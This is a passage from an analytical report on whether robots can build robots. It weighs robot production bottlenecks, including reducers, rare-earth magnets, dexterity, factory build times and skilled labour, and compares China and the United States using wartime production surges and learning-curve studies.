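The wire harness is the bundle of cables that runs through the arm. Fritz and colleagues watched a trial in which a collaborative robot lifted the harness, guided it to a half-finished frame and gave the worker a spoken prompt to begin. The robot carried the weight, leaving the delicate work to the person. FANUC describes a similar division of labour for heavy units in machine-tool assembly.

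Closure falls with distance from the assembly line. Machines do nearly all the machining and assembly, but FANUC buys its chips and raw metals, which other firms' factories and workers produce. Of the rows in the table, machine tools are the most troubling for a self-sustaining loop, because they cut the parts for all the others and people still assemble their spindles.

Closure looks higher for a country than for a single company, since the suppliers may be in the same country. KUKA's plant comes closest to a measured example. Its operations director told Wang that most of its core components were made locally in early 2025, "except for some large reducers". The NASA study also expected its lunar factory to lack parts that are hard to make precisely, though those parts were small. Midea has since closed some of the gap. Huanqiu's *工业机器人,迈向“全能选手”* reports that Midea now produces reducers,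 servo motors and drives for heavy robots in China. The 80–90% figure for Shunde is still only a guide, because it covers parts but not the machines that make them, and the missing parts may be worth more than the average one.

Information is the least closed of NASA's three categories, because engineers design the parts, write the programs and decide what to do when something unexpected breaks. FANUC offers more than 16,000 kinds of repair, stocks over 3 million spare parts and has more than 280 service locations. Without this kind of repair service, a stock of robots would slowly stop working.

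### Could the arms already installed join in?

Most factory robots would need a lot of new equipment before they could make other robots. Huanqiu's *2025世界机器人大会解码工业机器人跃迁* divides them into programmable arms that need their surroundings arranged for them, newer robots that can sense and adapt to some extent, and humanoids meant to adapt on their own. Programmable arms, the oldest and still the most numerous group, repeat a fixed task, such as welding a car door, without detecting whether the part is there.

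To give this arm a new job, a factory has to buy or make a gripper for the new part and a fixture to hold it. It may also need a camera to find the part and a force sensor to detect contact. If people work nearby, the cell needs a fence or a safety system such as the ABB software that lets robots and people share a space. Engineers then write and test the program, and the factory earns nothing from the line in the meantime. The price of the arm covers none of this. If the arm were a third of the cost of a finished cell, reusing it would save at most that third, and less if the old arm had the wrong reach or strength.

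The robot arm itself is rarely the obstacle. At FANUC's Tsukuba plant, robots handle awkward shapes because they can swap hands, find parts by camera and adjust their grip to the size of the workpiece. Robots have also taken over some of the resetting. At a plant that brought all its machining together in June 2024, FANUC automated the supply of cutting fluid and the exchange of chuck jaws, the clamps that hold a part in a lathe. However, people had planned for these changes in advance, and converting a line from car doors to robot frames is a much bigger task.

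Better AI could lower the cost of conversion by replacing much of the programming. In October 2026, FANUC announced a vision system for machining with the slogan "Zero Programming. Just Place the Workpiece." The announcement gives no error rate, but the system addresses the right problem for installed arms. ABB's modular cells and the rotating workstations at Liuzhou also make it easier to switch between products that the designers foresaw.

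Robot arms in the metal and machinery industry already weld frames and load machine tools, so they could switch to making robot parts with fewer changes than arms that pack food or sort phone components. China's large lead in that industry therefore matters more for building robots with robots than its lead in the total number of arms.

### AI models that control robots in factories

An AI model for robot control turns camera images, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements. Developers hope it will handle a misplaced part, where a fixed program would fail. A manufacturer can judge whether such a model can take over a factory job by looking at the task, how often the robot succeeds, how fast it works compared with a person, and how long it runs before someone has to intervene.

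The best-documented factory trial provides a good answer to the first of these. Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months of 2025. It picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW said in June 2026, according to Mixnews, that the robot helped make more than 30,000 cars. A trial of that length is much stronger evidence than a demonstration video. But the number of cars measures how much work passed through the station, and it would be the same whether the robot needed help once a month or ten times a day, as long as people were there to keep the line moving.

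Small error rates add up over the steps of an assembly line, so a success rate that sounds excellent in a laboratory can still leave plenty of work for people in a factory. If each step on a 24-step line like the one at Foshan succeeds 99% of the time, about 2,100 of every 10,000 robots will need someone to step in. At 99.9% per step, the number falls to about 240.

Robots stop the line much less often if they can retry a failed step. At Tsukuba, when a camera fails to find a part, the system repeats the step without stopping the line. If a robot handles one part a minute and fails 1% of the time, it stops on average every 100 minutes. If it can try again, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 parts, or about once a week of continuous running. This may be how unmanned cells run for so long with imperfect vision. Retrying works only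 when the failure does no damage, so it doesn't help if the robot has bent a pin or stripped a thread.

Most of the other evidence is also about robots moving things. UBTECH's humanoids carry and stack parts at Liuzhou. Huanqiu reports a more ambitious use at Midea's washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, where a humanoid inspects and maintains equipment. A robot that did the maintenance reliably would remove one of the main reasons people remain in automated plants. Huanqiu lists the robot's tasks but gives no results, so its report is better evidence of what companies want from robots than of what robots can do.

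These trials all use new humanoids, so they do not show that the same models would make millions of older arms more capable, although in principle an arm with a camera and a suitable controller could run such a model. FANUC's new vision system is closer to that use. Investors and consultants whom 康 interviewed expected humanoids to reach commercial scale in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, and one blamed the wait on a combination of cost, reliability and poor fit with real jobs. Getting from the first useful model to a plant that can run without staff may take several years of hard trials in ordinary factories.

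### Does a large fleet produce useful training data?

China's two million arms record a lot of data, but most of it describes the health of the machine, so it may give Chinese AI developers less of a lead than its volume suggests. FANUC's monitoring system covers mechanical condition, the production process, periodic maintenance and the state of the system, according to Robotics & Automation News (2017). Engineers can use such data to predict when a part will wear out, but it contains little information about how to pick up a loose cable. It is also repetitive, because an arm may make the same movement a million times.

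Robot makers often cannot use the data from their customers' robots. After Midea bid for KUKA in 2016, German carmakers feared that thousands of connected robots would reveal their products and production volumes to Chinese competitors. According to Fritz and colleagues, KUKA's chief executive replied that the purchase contract excluded any access to customers' data. FANUC processed data close to the machine and kept it out of cloud providers' data centres. A country's robot arms belong to many companies with good reasons to keep their processes secret, so pooling the data from two million arms would be difficult.

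FANUC uses repair records from its large fleet in product development, which probably makes its robots more reliable. Teaching a model to move is a different task, and Chinese developers are mostly collecting new data for it. In May 2026 Foshan opened a training centre where rows of robots repeat movements under observation, and technicians clean and label the recordings before developers use them. RoboMIND, a dataset from a humanoid research centre in Beijing, contains more than 300,000 recorded movements from 700 industrial tasks, according to Rzeczpospolita. There would be less reason to collect this data if the existing fleet already produced what the models need.

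RoboMIND is also open to anyone and has had more than 20 million downloads. It may strengthen Chinese robotics, but American developers can learn from it too. The Foshan centre is a better example of a local advantage. Its manager says that the city has fewer top researchers than Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen, but many skilled workers and a wide range of factories for trying things out. On this view, the installed base is useful as a place to collect data, and a country benefits only if someone collects it.

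Lu Kelin, a technology entrepreneur whom 康 quotes, is more optimistic. He thinks a robot company that builds its own database of industrial processes, such as welding or plastic moulding, could become as central to factories as Android is to phones, and that one without such data would end up as a low-margin assembler. This is plausible for individual processes, but the data advantage remains a hypothesis because no published result from these plants yet shows that data from ordinary production arms has improved a control model.

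### The dispute over dexterity

Sceptics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks argue that human hands depend on touch, and that a model trained mainly on video lacks the information it needs. A person threading a cable through a frame feels when it snags, how hard to pull and whether the connector has clicked. Cameras capture very little of this. If the sceptics are right, more video would not solve the problem, however many robots or workers recorded it.

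FANUC's history is the best support for this argument. The company makes the robots, has a strong commercial reason to remove the last worker, and designs the product the robots assemble, so it can change the product to suit them. Yet after well over a decade of experience, it still needed a person to fasten the harness in 2018, and its chief executive conceded that machines had trouble with all soft materials. In 2026 its workers were still assembling spindles and heavy units. The remaining tasks have not been automated because they are difficult, so past progress on the easy ones may be a poor guide to how fast the rest will be automated. Later models of growth need to account for such tasks, since even a small share of them can limit overall growth.

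Factories have rarely needed anything like a human hand. At Tsukuba, magnets, suction cups and interchangeable fingers handle complicated metal parts, and FANUC's robots now do assembly work that only people could do before. Engineers achieved much of this by changing the task. For example, they had one robot hold a part while another worked on it, so people no longer had to clamp it by hand. Designers could likewise replace a cable's loose wires with rigid connectors.

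A skilled person operating a plain two-fingered gripper by remote control can show whether the hand or the control is at fault. If the person can do the job, the gripper is good enough and the robot needs better software. If the person fails because the gripper cannot feel or hold the part, better AI alone will not help. The factory evidence suggests that better control is enough for loading machines and placing sheet metal. For cables and fine fitting, sceptics who doubt that better control is enough still have the stronger case, at least until a plant reports doing these jobs for months without people.

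Who gains from the installed base depends on whether the main obstacle is control or hardware. If it is control, good software could make millions of existing arms more useful, and the country with the most arms would benefit most once it had the software. If robots need new hands with a sense of touch, many of the old arms would lose their value for building robots. China's two million arms would then matter less than its suppliers of the small motors, gears and sensors needed to make the hands.

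## How fast robot production could rise after a surge in demand

If engineers solved the remaining problems of control and dexterity, buyers would want far more robots than today's factories make. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could catch up in two ways. First, they look at how fast robot production is growing today and how fast production of other complex goods, such as tanks in the Second World War, grew after a sudden jump in demand. Second, they look at what manufacturers would need, chiefly factories and parts, and work out which would run short.

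The estimates assume that money is no obstacle, that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion without advanced AI planning it, and that robots do little of the work of building more robots. They therefore cover the years between the first capable robots and a self-sustaining loop of robots building robots. Existing factories and suppliers should matter most in those years, because producers have little else to expand from.

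### Output in 2025 and recent growth

The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of world production. The last column shows yearly growth, calculated from their doubling times for the 2022 to 2025 trend.

| | Output, 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years | 9% |
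| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

The humanoid trend is the fastest of these and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can do little useful work. If the trend continued, it would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. They put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection and security work.

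China may be able to raise production faster than the eight-year doubling time for arms suggests. Its output of industrial robots rose by 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters* (2026), a rate that would double output in under three years. 王 (2026), in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*, gives a rise of 26% for October but 32.3% for January to October. These figures cannot all be right unless the statistics office revised its data, so the most precise estimate they support is growth of between a quarter and a third. China's official category of industrial robots is also wider than the IFR's.

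### Humanoid counts for 2026

Humanoid output kept growing at close to its earlier pace in 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

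Chinese industry bodies give higher numbers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that one alliance claimed over 30,000 shipments for Chinese makers alone, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a figure of over 40,000 from another. The three research firms' figures are much closer to each other and are probably more reliable.

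Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for the whole year implies a doubling time of a little more than seven months. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated shipments at over 13,000 (cited in Fortune, 2026), while IDC estimated about 18,000 (cited in CGTN, 2026). At the present pace, shipments would grow from the lower estimate to the higher one in three to four months.

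More of these robots now do practical work, but most still do not. IDC found that about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres, down from 84% a year earlier. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehousing at 5%, together about 4,000 robots in half a year. Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%, but that may well include robots hired out to entertain crowds. In the third quarter, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept and said most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. The doubts about demand in 2025 therefore still apply.

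Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 according to IDC, or more than 97% according to Smart Analytics Global. IDC reports that Chinese customers bought about 78% of them. The American makers Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, according to Omdia. China's share is much larger in humanoids than in industrial robots, but the number of humanoids is small. Tesla hopes to make 20,000 humanoids a week, roughly what the whole world shipped in the first half of 2026. If a rival built a plant of that size, China would keep its production lead only if Chinese suppliers and factories could expand equally fast.

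### Which parts would run out first

Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers, which slow a small motor's output and increase its force enough to lift a heavy limb, are much scarcer.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number in a typical humanoid:

| Type of reducer | Where the robot uses it | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids it could supply |
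|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Load-bearing joints such as the thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Each robot needs all three types, so the lowest number is the limit on production. That limit, 500,000 humanoids a year, is about 30 times the output of 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in about two and a half years, even without a surge in demand.

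The true ceiling is lower because the calculation assigns every reducer in the world to humanoids, and makers of industrial arms need reducers too. If other customers kept half the supply, only 250,000 humanoids a year would be possible. A country that diverted reducers from arms to humanoids would also slow the growth of its stock of ordinary robots. There would be enough torque sensors and precision encoders, which measure force and position, for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for 1.5 million. These last two figures are probably too low, since public data on production are scarce.

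Dexterous hands would sharply reduce the number of robots that present gear output could supply. The robot in the calculation is a low-to-middling model with simple hands and 22 reducers. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. Tripling would add 44 reducers. If all of these were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 strain wave gears, and present world output would supply about 214,000 robots. If each of the 100 hand actuators needed its own strain wave gear, the number would fall to about 107,000. The actual number may be lower still, because finger gears are much smaller than the others and existing gear plants may not be able to make them in quantity.

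Production of such hands has barely begun. AgiLink, a spin-off of the leading humanoid maker AgiBot, has made just over 15,000 of them, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is enough for 7,500 two-handed robots.

Denain and Rivière doubt that robot hands will limit the first wave of humanoids, because warehouse work and light manufacturing need less dexterity and good software has let simple grippers do precise jobs. That seems right for the robots that will sell first. But robots that build robots may need better hands, since FANUC still gave cable fitting and other fine work to people. Manufacturers may be able to produce simple humanoids quickly but still lack enough of the models that could replace the last workers in a robot plant.

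### Who makes the parts, and what export controls have done

Japanese companies are the established makers of precision reducers, and Chinese companies are taking business from them by investing heavily and accepting lower profits. The humanoid maker Unitree designs its own motors and reducers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). In Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), an executive at a Shenzhen robot firm claims the company buys more than 90% of its key parts within China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet relaying Chinese state television, but the company's own figure is close to the 80–90% that KUKA gave for its Guangdong plant.

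American production partly relies on the same suppliers. In September 2026, Tesla approved the Chinese firms Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua to mass-produce parts for its Optimus humanoid, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Optimus, the American humanoid with the largest production plans, therefore also depends on China's installed base, at least for now.

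China's strongest hold is on rare-earth magnets, which make small electric motors powerful. Denain and Rivière do not list magnets among the parts that might run short, perhaps because the risk is more about politics than capacity. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and makes 94% of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a weak source for the exact number, but its refining figure of 91% agrees with Global Rift's.

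In April 2025, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets. In October 2025 it added five more elements and extended the rules to goods that foreign firms make with Chinese rare earths. A month later, after a summit with the United States, it suspended the October rules for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licence requirement remains in force. China has also suspended a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but it still forbids exports to American military users, VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports.

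These controls have not stopped American humanoid production. Tesla started its line a year and a half after the licences began, though the line is still small. A million humanoids, each with 22 geared joints and one motor per joint, would need 22 million motors, and an official could hold up the whole programme by delaying the licences. This threat will weaken as other countries build their own magnet plants, but until they do, a rival cannot use better AI to make up for motors it cannot buy.

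### How long a factory takes

Denain and Rivière compare the time needed to build a new plant with the time needed to convert an old one:

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| New plant in China, with money no object | 6–9 months |
| New plant in China, usual | 10–12 months |
| New plant in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Converting an American car plant | 6–10 months |

The six-to-nine-month figure rests largely on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Construction of the plant is also reported to have taken 168 days. If those are working days, at five a week, they come to just under eight months, so the two figures cover almost the same period. If they are calendar days, they come to five and a half months, and installing and testing equipment would have taken the remaining two and a half. Eight months is the better benchmark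 either way, because a plant needs working equipment before it can produce anything. It still leaves out the planning before groundbreaking and the slow rise to full output after trial production.

At normal speeds, China builds factories a little over twice as fast as the West. The headline gap is larger because it compares the six to nine months China might manage in a rush with the two years Western projects normally take. In the first wave of expansion, Western producers could avoid the delay of building new factories by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to switch its large Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars. China's speed would matter more in later waves, once its rivals had used up the plants that were easy to convert.

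Tesla has tried converting part of a car plant to make humanoid robots. The last Model S and Model X cars left its plant in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and on 21 October the company announced that the same space was producing Optimus robots, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The conversion took about five and a half months, including 46 days to clear out the old line. That total is slightly less than Denain and Rivière's range for car plants.

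Tesla has not published how many robots the line makes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that output will depend on the weakest link in the supply chain, as 易 (2026) recounts in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The hands, with their custom gears, are the hardest part of the hardware. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk is targeting 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. At that rate, Tesla would need twice as many planetary reducers as the world makes if Optimus used the same mix of reducers as Denain and Rivière's humanoid. Tesla could reuse the old car plant's building, but the plant did not come with suppliers of humanoid parts.

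Figure built a new line for its humanoids in the United States and raised its rate from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. By then it had delivered just over 350 of that model. A line running day and night at one an hour would make 350 in about two weeks, so the company has reached the higher rate but hasn't shown that it can sustain it.

Large-scale production would also need many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They expect 40,000 people to build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Their estimate for running the plants may be much too low. The American firm Agility Robotics plans 500 staff for its 70,000-square-foot humanoid plant, and the same number of staff per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 workers.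 Matching FANUC's output of about 20 robots a year per employee of the parent company would take 500,000 workers. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but a sixfold reduction is a lot to assume. A country with many experienced factory workers could therefore benefit more from that workforce than the original estimate suggests.

### What wartime expansions show about a prior base

Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after six surges in demand to see how much a surge can speed up growth. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

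| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

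Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the cases most like robots, excluding rubber at the high end and drones at the low end. Applying this range to quadrupeds gives a doubling time of five to eight months. They give 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. Arms have the slowest trend of the three, and multiplying their current annual growth factor of 1.09 by the same range gives a doubling time of roughly 10 to 20 months, far shorter than the current eight years.

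The American cases are the best test of whether existing industry mattered, because the same government was fighting the same war with the same powers. Car factories switched to military vehicles, and the output of planes and tanks grew enormously for years. The United States had almost no industry to convert to synthetic rubber production, and building one took four years despite massive public spending. This supports the view that existing capacity saves time, though a chemical industry differs from an assembly line in other ways.

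Rubber, the newcomer, also had the highest growth multiplier, mainly because it started from next to nothing. Its output multiplied by 4.65 each year for four years, an almost 470-fold increase that only an industry starting that small could achieve. The same caution applies to growth rates for today's humanoid robots.

A producer can start without its own industrial base if others have one and are willing to sell. Ukrainian production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in small workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year. (The worldwide multiplier of 1.32 is far too low to describe that rise, so it is presumably an average over a wider industry.) The workshops had no assembly plants, but a small drone consists mostly of motors, cameras, batteries and electronics that factories elsewhere already made in huge numbers.

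Humanoids combine features of all these cases. Assembling one resembles assembling a car, so a country with car plants can convert them as the United States did in wartime. Most of the electronics are as easy to buy as a drone's. Precision reducers and magnets are more like rubber, because a country that lost access to foreign supplies would have to build an industry to make them before it could build many robots. The United States could match China's lead in assembly lines fairly easily, but matching its lead in reducers and magnets would be much harder.

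Someone also has to mobilise the industrial base. In wartime, governments redirected whole industries and guaranteed sales. Private demand for robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be even larger, but no company could order its competitors' suppliers to switch products. Denain and Rivière leave open whether the wartime cases make their estimates too high or too low.

### The range for 2030

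Denain and Rivière imagine the surge in demand arriving at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. The wartime growth rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their analysis of factories and parts gives lower numbers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

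The second set of estimates is lower because producers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid growth. These estimates are also largely forecasts of reducer output. Present expansion plans should raise that output about fourfold by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids. A surge in demand might raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

A tenfold rise over three years means output more than doubles every year, somewhat faster than Soviet tank production grew. A thirtyfold rise means output triples every year, faster than American fighter production grew. Reducers are simpler to make than chips, with tolerances in micrometres and no need for clean rooms, so a tenfold rise is believable. A thirtyfold rise would require a crash programme as successful as nearly any in the table, in an industry that depends on precision grinding machines.

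Market forecasters expect much less without a surge. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million humanoids a year by 2030. IDC (2026) forecast just over 510,000, which IDC raised to more than 750,000 within about five months. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The first two forecasts reach or pass the present reducer ceiling, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for China alone comes close to it, so suppliers would have to expand even without a surge.

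Todd (2025) is far more optimistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arguing that the world could make about a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, especially car plants, because the robots would need a similar quantity of material to current car production. Car plants do handle enough metal, but a billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers a year, about 2,000 times present output. Todd's estimate is therefore a measure of general manufacturing capacity, little of which can yet make the scarcest parts.

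### When robots join the work

Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten these timelines eventually, by helping to build factories, make parts and collect training data. Labour in assembly plants is probably the easiest constraint for robots to remove. Suppose making 10 million humanoids a year takes 500,000 workers, and each humanoid can do one worker's job. The plants would then need less than three weeks to produce enough robots to replace their entire staff.

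Removing that constraint would not by itself produce more reducers. Robots would also have to run the gear plants and the suppliers behind them. In their summary on the forum GreaterWrong, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated robot factories using current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year.

That is slower than the expansion Denain and Rivière call plausible. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling every six to eight months, without any help from robots. This pace is possible because producers take over car plants, reducers and workers from other industries. Once they have used these up, they must build new capacity from scratch, and growth would slow towards the yearly rate unless better technology raised that rate. A country with four times as much capacity to convert could keep up the faster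 pace for two more doublings.

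## Skilled workers and production experience

A car plant that switches to making robots keeps its building and many of its machines, but its staff still have to learn how to make robots. According to one view of manufacturing, this know-how is the scarce part of an industrial base. Workers, engineers and suppliers have it, and much of it is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully write it down. On this view, a country that buys its rival's machines does not get the rival's ability to use them.

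China's history with robots partly supports this. For years after China became the largest robot market, foreign companies supplied most of its robots, so China did not quickly learn to make robots by owning many of them. Chinese makers started well behind those in Japan and Germany but now outsell foreign makers in China, so a lack of know-how can evidently delay a country for years without shutting it out of the industry.

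### The Chinese and American workforces

The IFR's stock and density figures imply 12 to 13 million manufacturing employees in the United States. China's census count is roughly eight to ten times as high, depending on whether it includes the self-employed. On average, a Chinese worker produces about a fifth as much value as an American one at market exchange rates.

Comparisons of technicians and toolmakers are much rougher, because China counts skilled workers largely by vocational certificate and the United States by occupation. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in 2017 that America's tooling engineers might not fill a room, while China's would fill several football fields. He was exaggerating, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts more than 50,000 tool and die makers, a related trade, and he had a commercial reason to defend making phones in China. The two countries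 have no common count of robot installers either, but Chinese factories installed nine times as many robots as American ones in 2025, so China's installers got far more practice.

China and the United States both report shortages of skilled workers. In 2017 three Chinese ministries forecast a shortfall of nearly 30 million skilled people in ten priority manufacturing fields by 2025. In 2024 Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, a US industry body, forecast that US manufacturers would need 3.8 million new workers by 2033 and might fail to fill half of those jobs. These forecasts suggest that neither country has many experienced people looking for work, so a crash programme to build robots would have to take toolmakers and technicians from other industries. The forecasts measure different things, though, and ministries that plan training and bodies that represent employers both have reasons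 to stress shortages.

### How experience reduces the labour in each unit

The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that each plane took less labour as a factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20% learning curve", in which every doubling of the total number built cuts the inputs per plane by 20%. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, writes the relationship for labour as:

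L = A · E^θ

Here *L* is the labour needed for one plane, *A* is a constant and *E* is experience, measured by the number of planes built so far. The exponent *θ* is negative, and on a 20% curve it is about −0.32. If the first plane takes a million hours, the second takes 800,000, the fourth 640,000 and the eighth 512,000. The hours halve by about the ninth plane but halve again only at about the 74th, so each early plane reduces the labour needed for the next one much more than each later plane does.

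Benkard tested the rule on Lockheed's records for the L-1011 airliner. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and the 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane had fallen by an average of 23% with each doubling of cumulative output, close to Wright's figure, but they rose again after the 112th plane.

A modern car plant can learn within weeks because it makes so many cars. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), Levitt, List and Syverson followed hundreds of processes along one assembly line as it started making new models. They mainly tracked defects rather than labour hours, and found that defects per car fell by about 70% in the first two months.

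Practice does not explain all of these gains. Jovanovic (1995) notes that they range from a few percent in some individual tasks to tenfold in assembling airframes, and that much apparent learning comes from costly investment at the start. Firms get lasting benefits from training staff, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment running, and a rival with enough money can make some of the same investments.

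The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced in the Second World War, are a well-known example of the difficulty. According to kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Leonard Rapping concluded in 1965 that the yards' rising productivity did not come from economies of scale or new technology. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used records from the National Archives to account for the yards' investment in equipment, which reduced the estimated effect of learning. He also found that the yards had achieved part of the productivity gain by letting quality slip.

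Wartime data are better than peacetime data for testing whether production experience lowers cost. In peacetime, low prices normally raise sales, so low cost can cause high output as well as result from it. During the war, military need largely determined how much factories made. Across American wartime products, growing experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in unit cost, and a general trend over time for the other half. A country that makes more robots than its rival would gain an advantage only from the part due to experience.

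### How much experience fades

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated that a Liberty shipyard would have kept only about 3% of its knowledge after a year without production. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero. His data also accounted for changes in the mix of ships, which could otherwise look like forgetting.

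Benkard's estimate for the L-1011 is in between, at about 39% of experience lost per year. Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year, and the company often could not rehire the people it had laid off. Union rules made the loss worse, because one vacancy could set off as many as ten job changes, each requiring some retraining. But a change of model may explain part of the rise in hours. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage and fewer doors, and experience with the earlier version only partly carried over.

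Stoppages do less damage when management stays in place. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes research on strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80 airliner. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to normal, even though the firms had replaced workers on the line. Supervisors and managers, who knew how to build the planes, had kept working.

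Steady worker turnover can hurt quality even on a line with simple jobs. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) linked repairs and replacements of nearly 50 million mobile devices to staffing records from the Chinese factories that made them, tracing each device to its assembly line and week. Each additional percentage point of worker turnover raised the failure rate by nearly 0.8%, according to a summary on the blog adigaskell. The effect is modest, but it appeared in a setting where much of the work requires little skill, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think* notes. Many of the faults emerged only after customers had used the devices, so a factory that expanded quickly with new staff might not notice the damage for months.

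### How much experience spreads

In the car plant, Levitt and colleagues found that workers were important for discovering improvements but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. The plant's systems for measuring and correcting problems preserved what workers had learned. When a second shift started, its defect rate was about as low as that of the first shift, whose workers had weeks more practice. This counts against the claim that only experienced workers have the know-how, but supports the weaker claim that know-how belongs to a working organisation and that a buyer of its machines would not automatically get it.

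Knowledge spread less easily between the wartime shipyards. Argote and colleagues found that yards that opened later started out more productive, so they had learned something from the earlier ones. Once running, though, a yard did not seem to benefit from what other yards were learning. A new yard could copy the design and general method but had to work out the rest itself.

The memory-chip industry may be the best comparison for two rival countries. Irwin and Klenow, whose 1994 study Benkard cites, found that a chip maker learned about three times as much from a unit of its own production as from a unit made by another firm. Learning spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. If robots are similar, American makers would learn from China's production, though less than Chinese makers would. Export controls and secrecy could reduce this learning,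 whereas chip makers of that period worked in a fairly open market.

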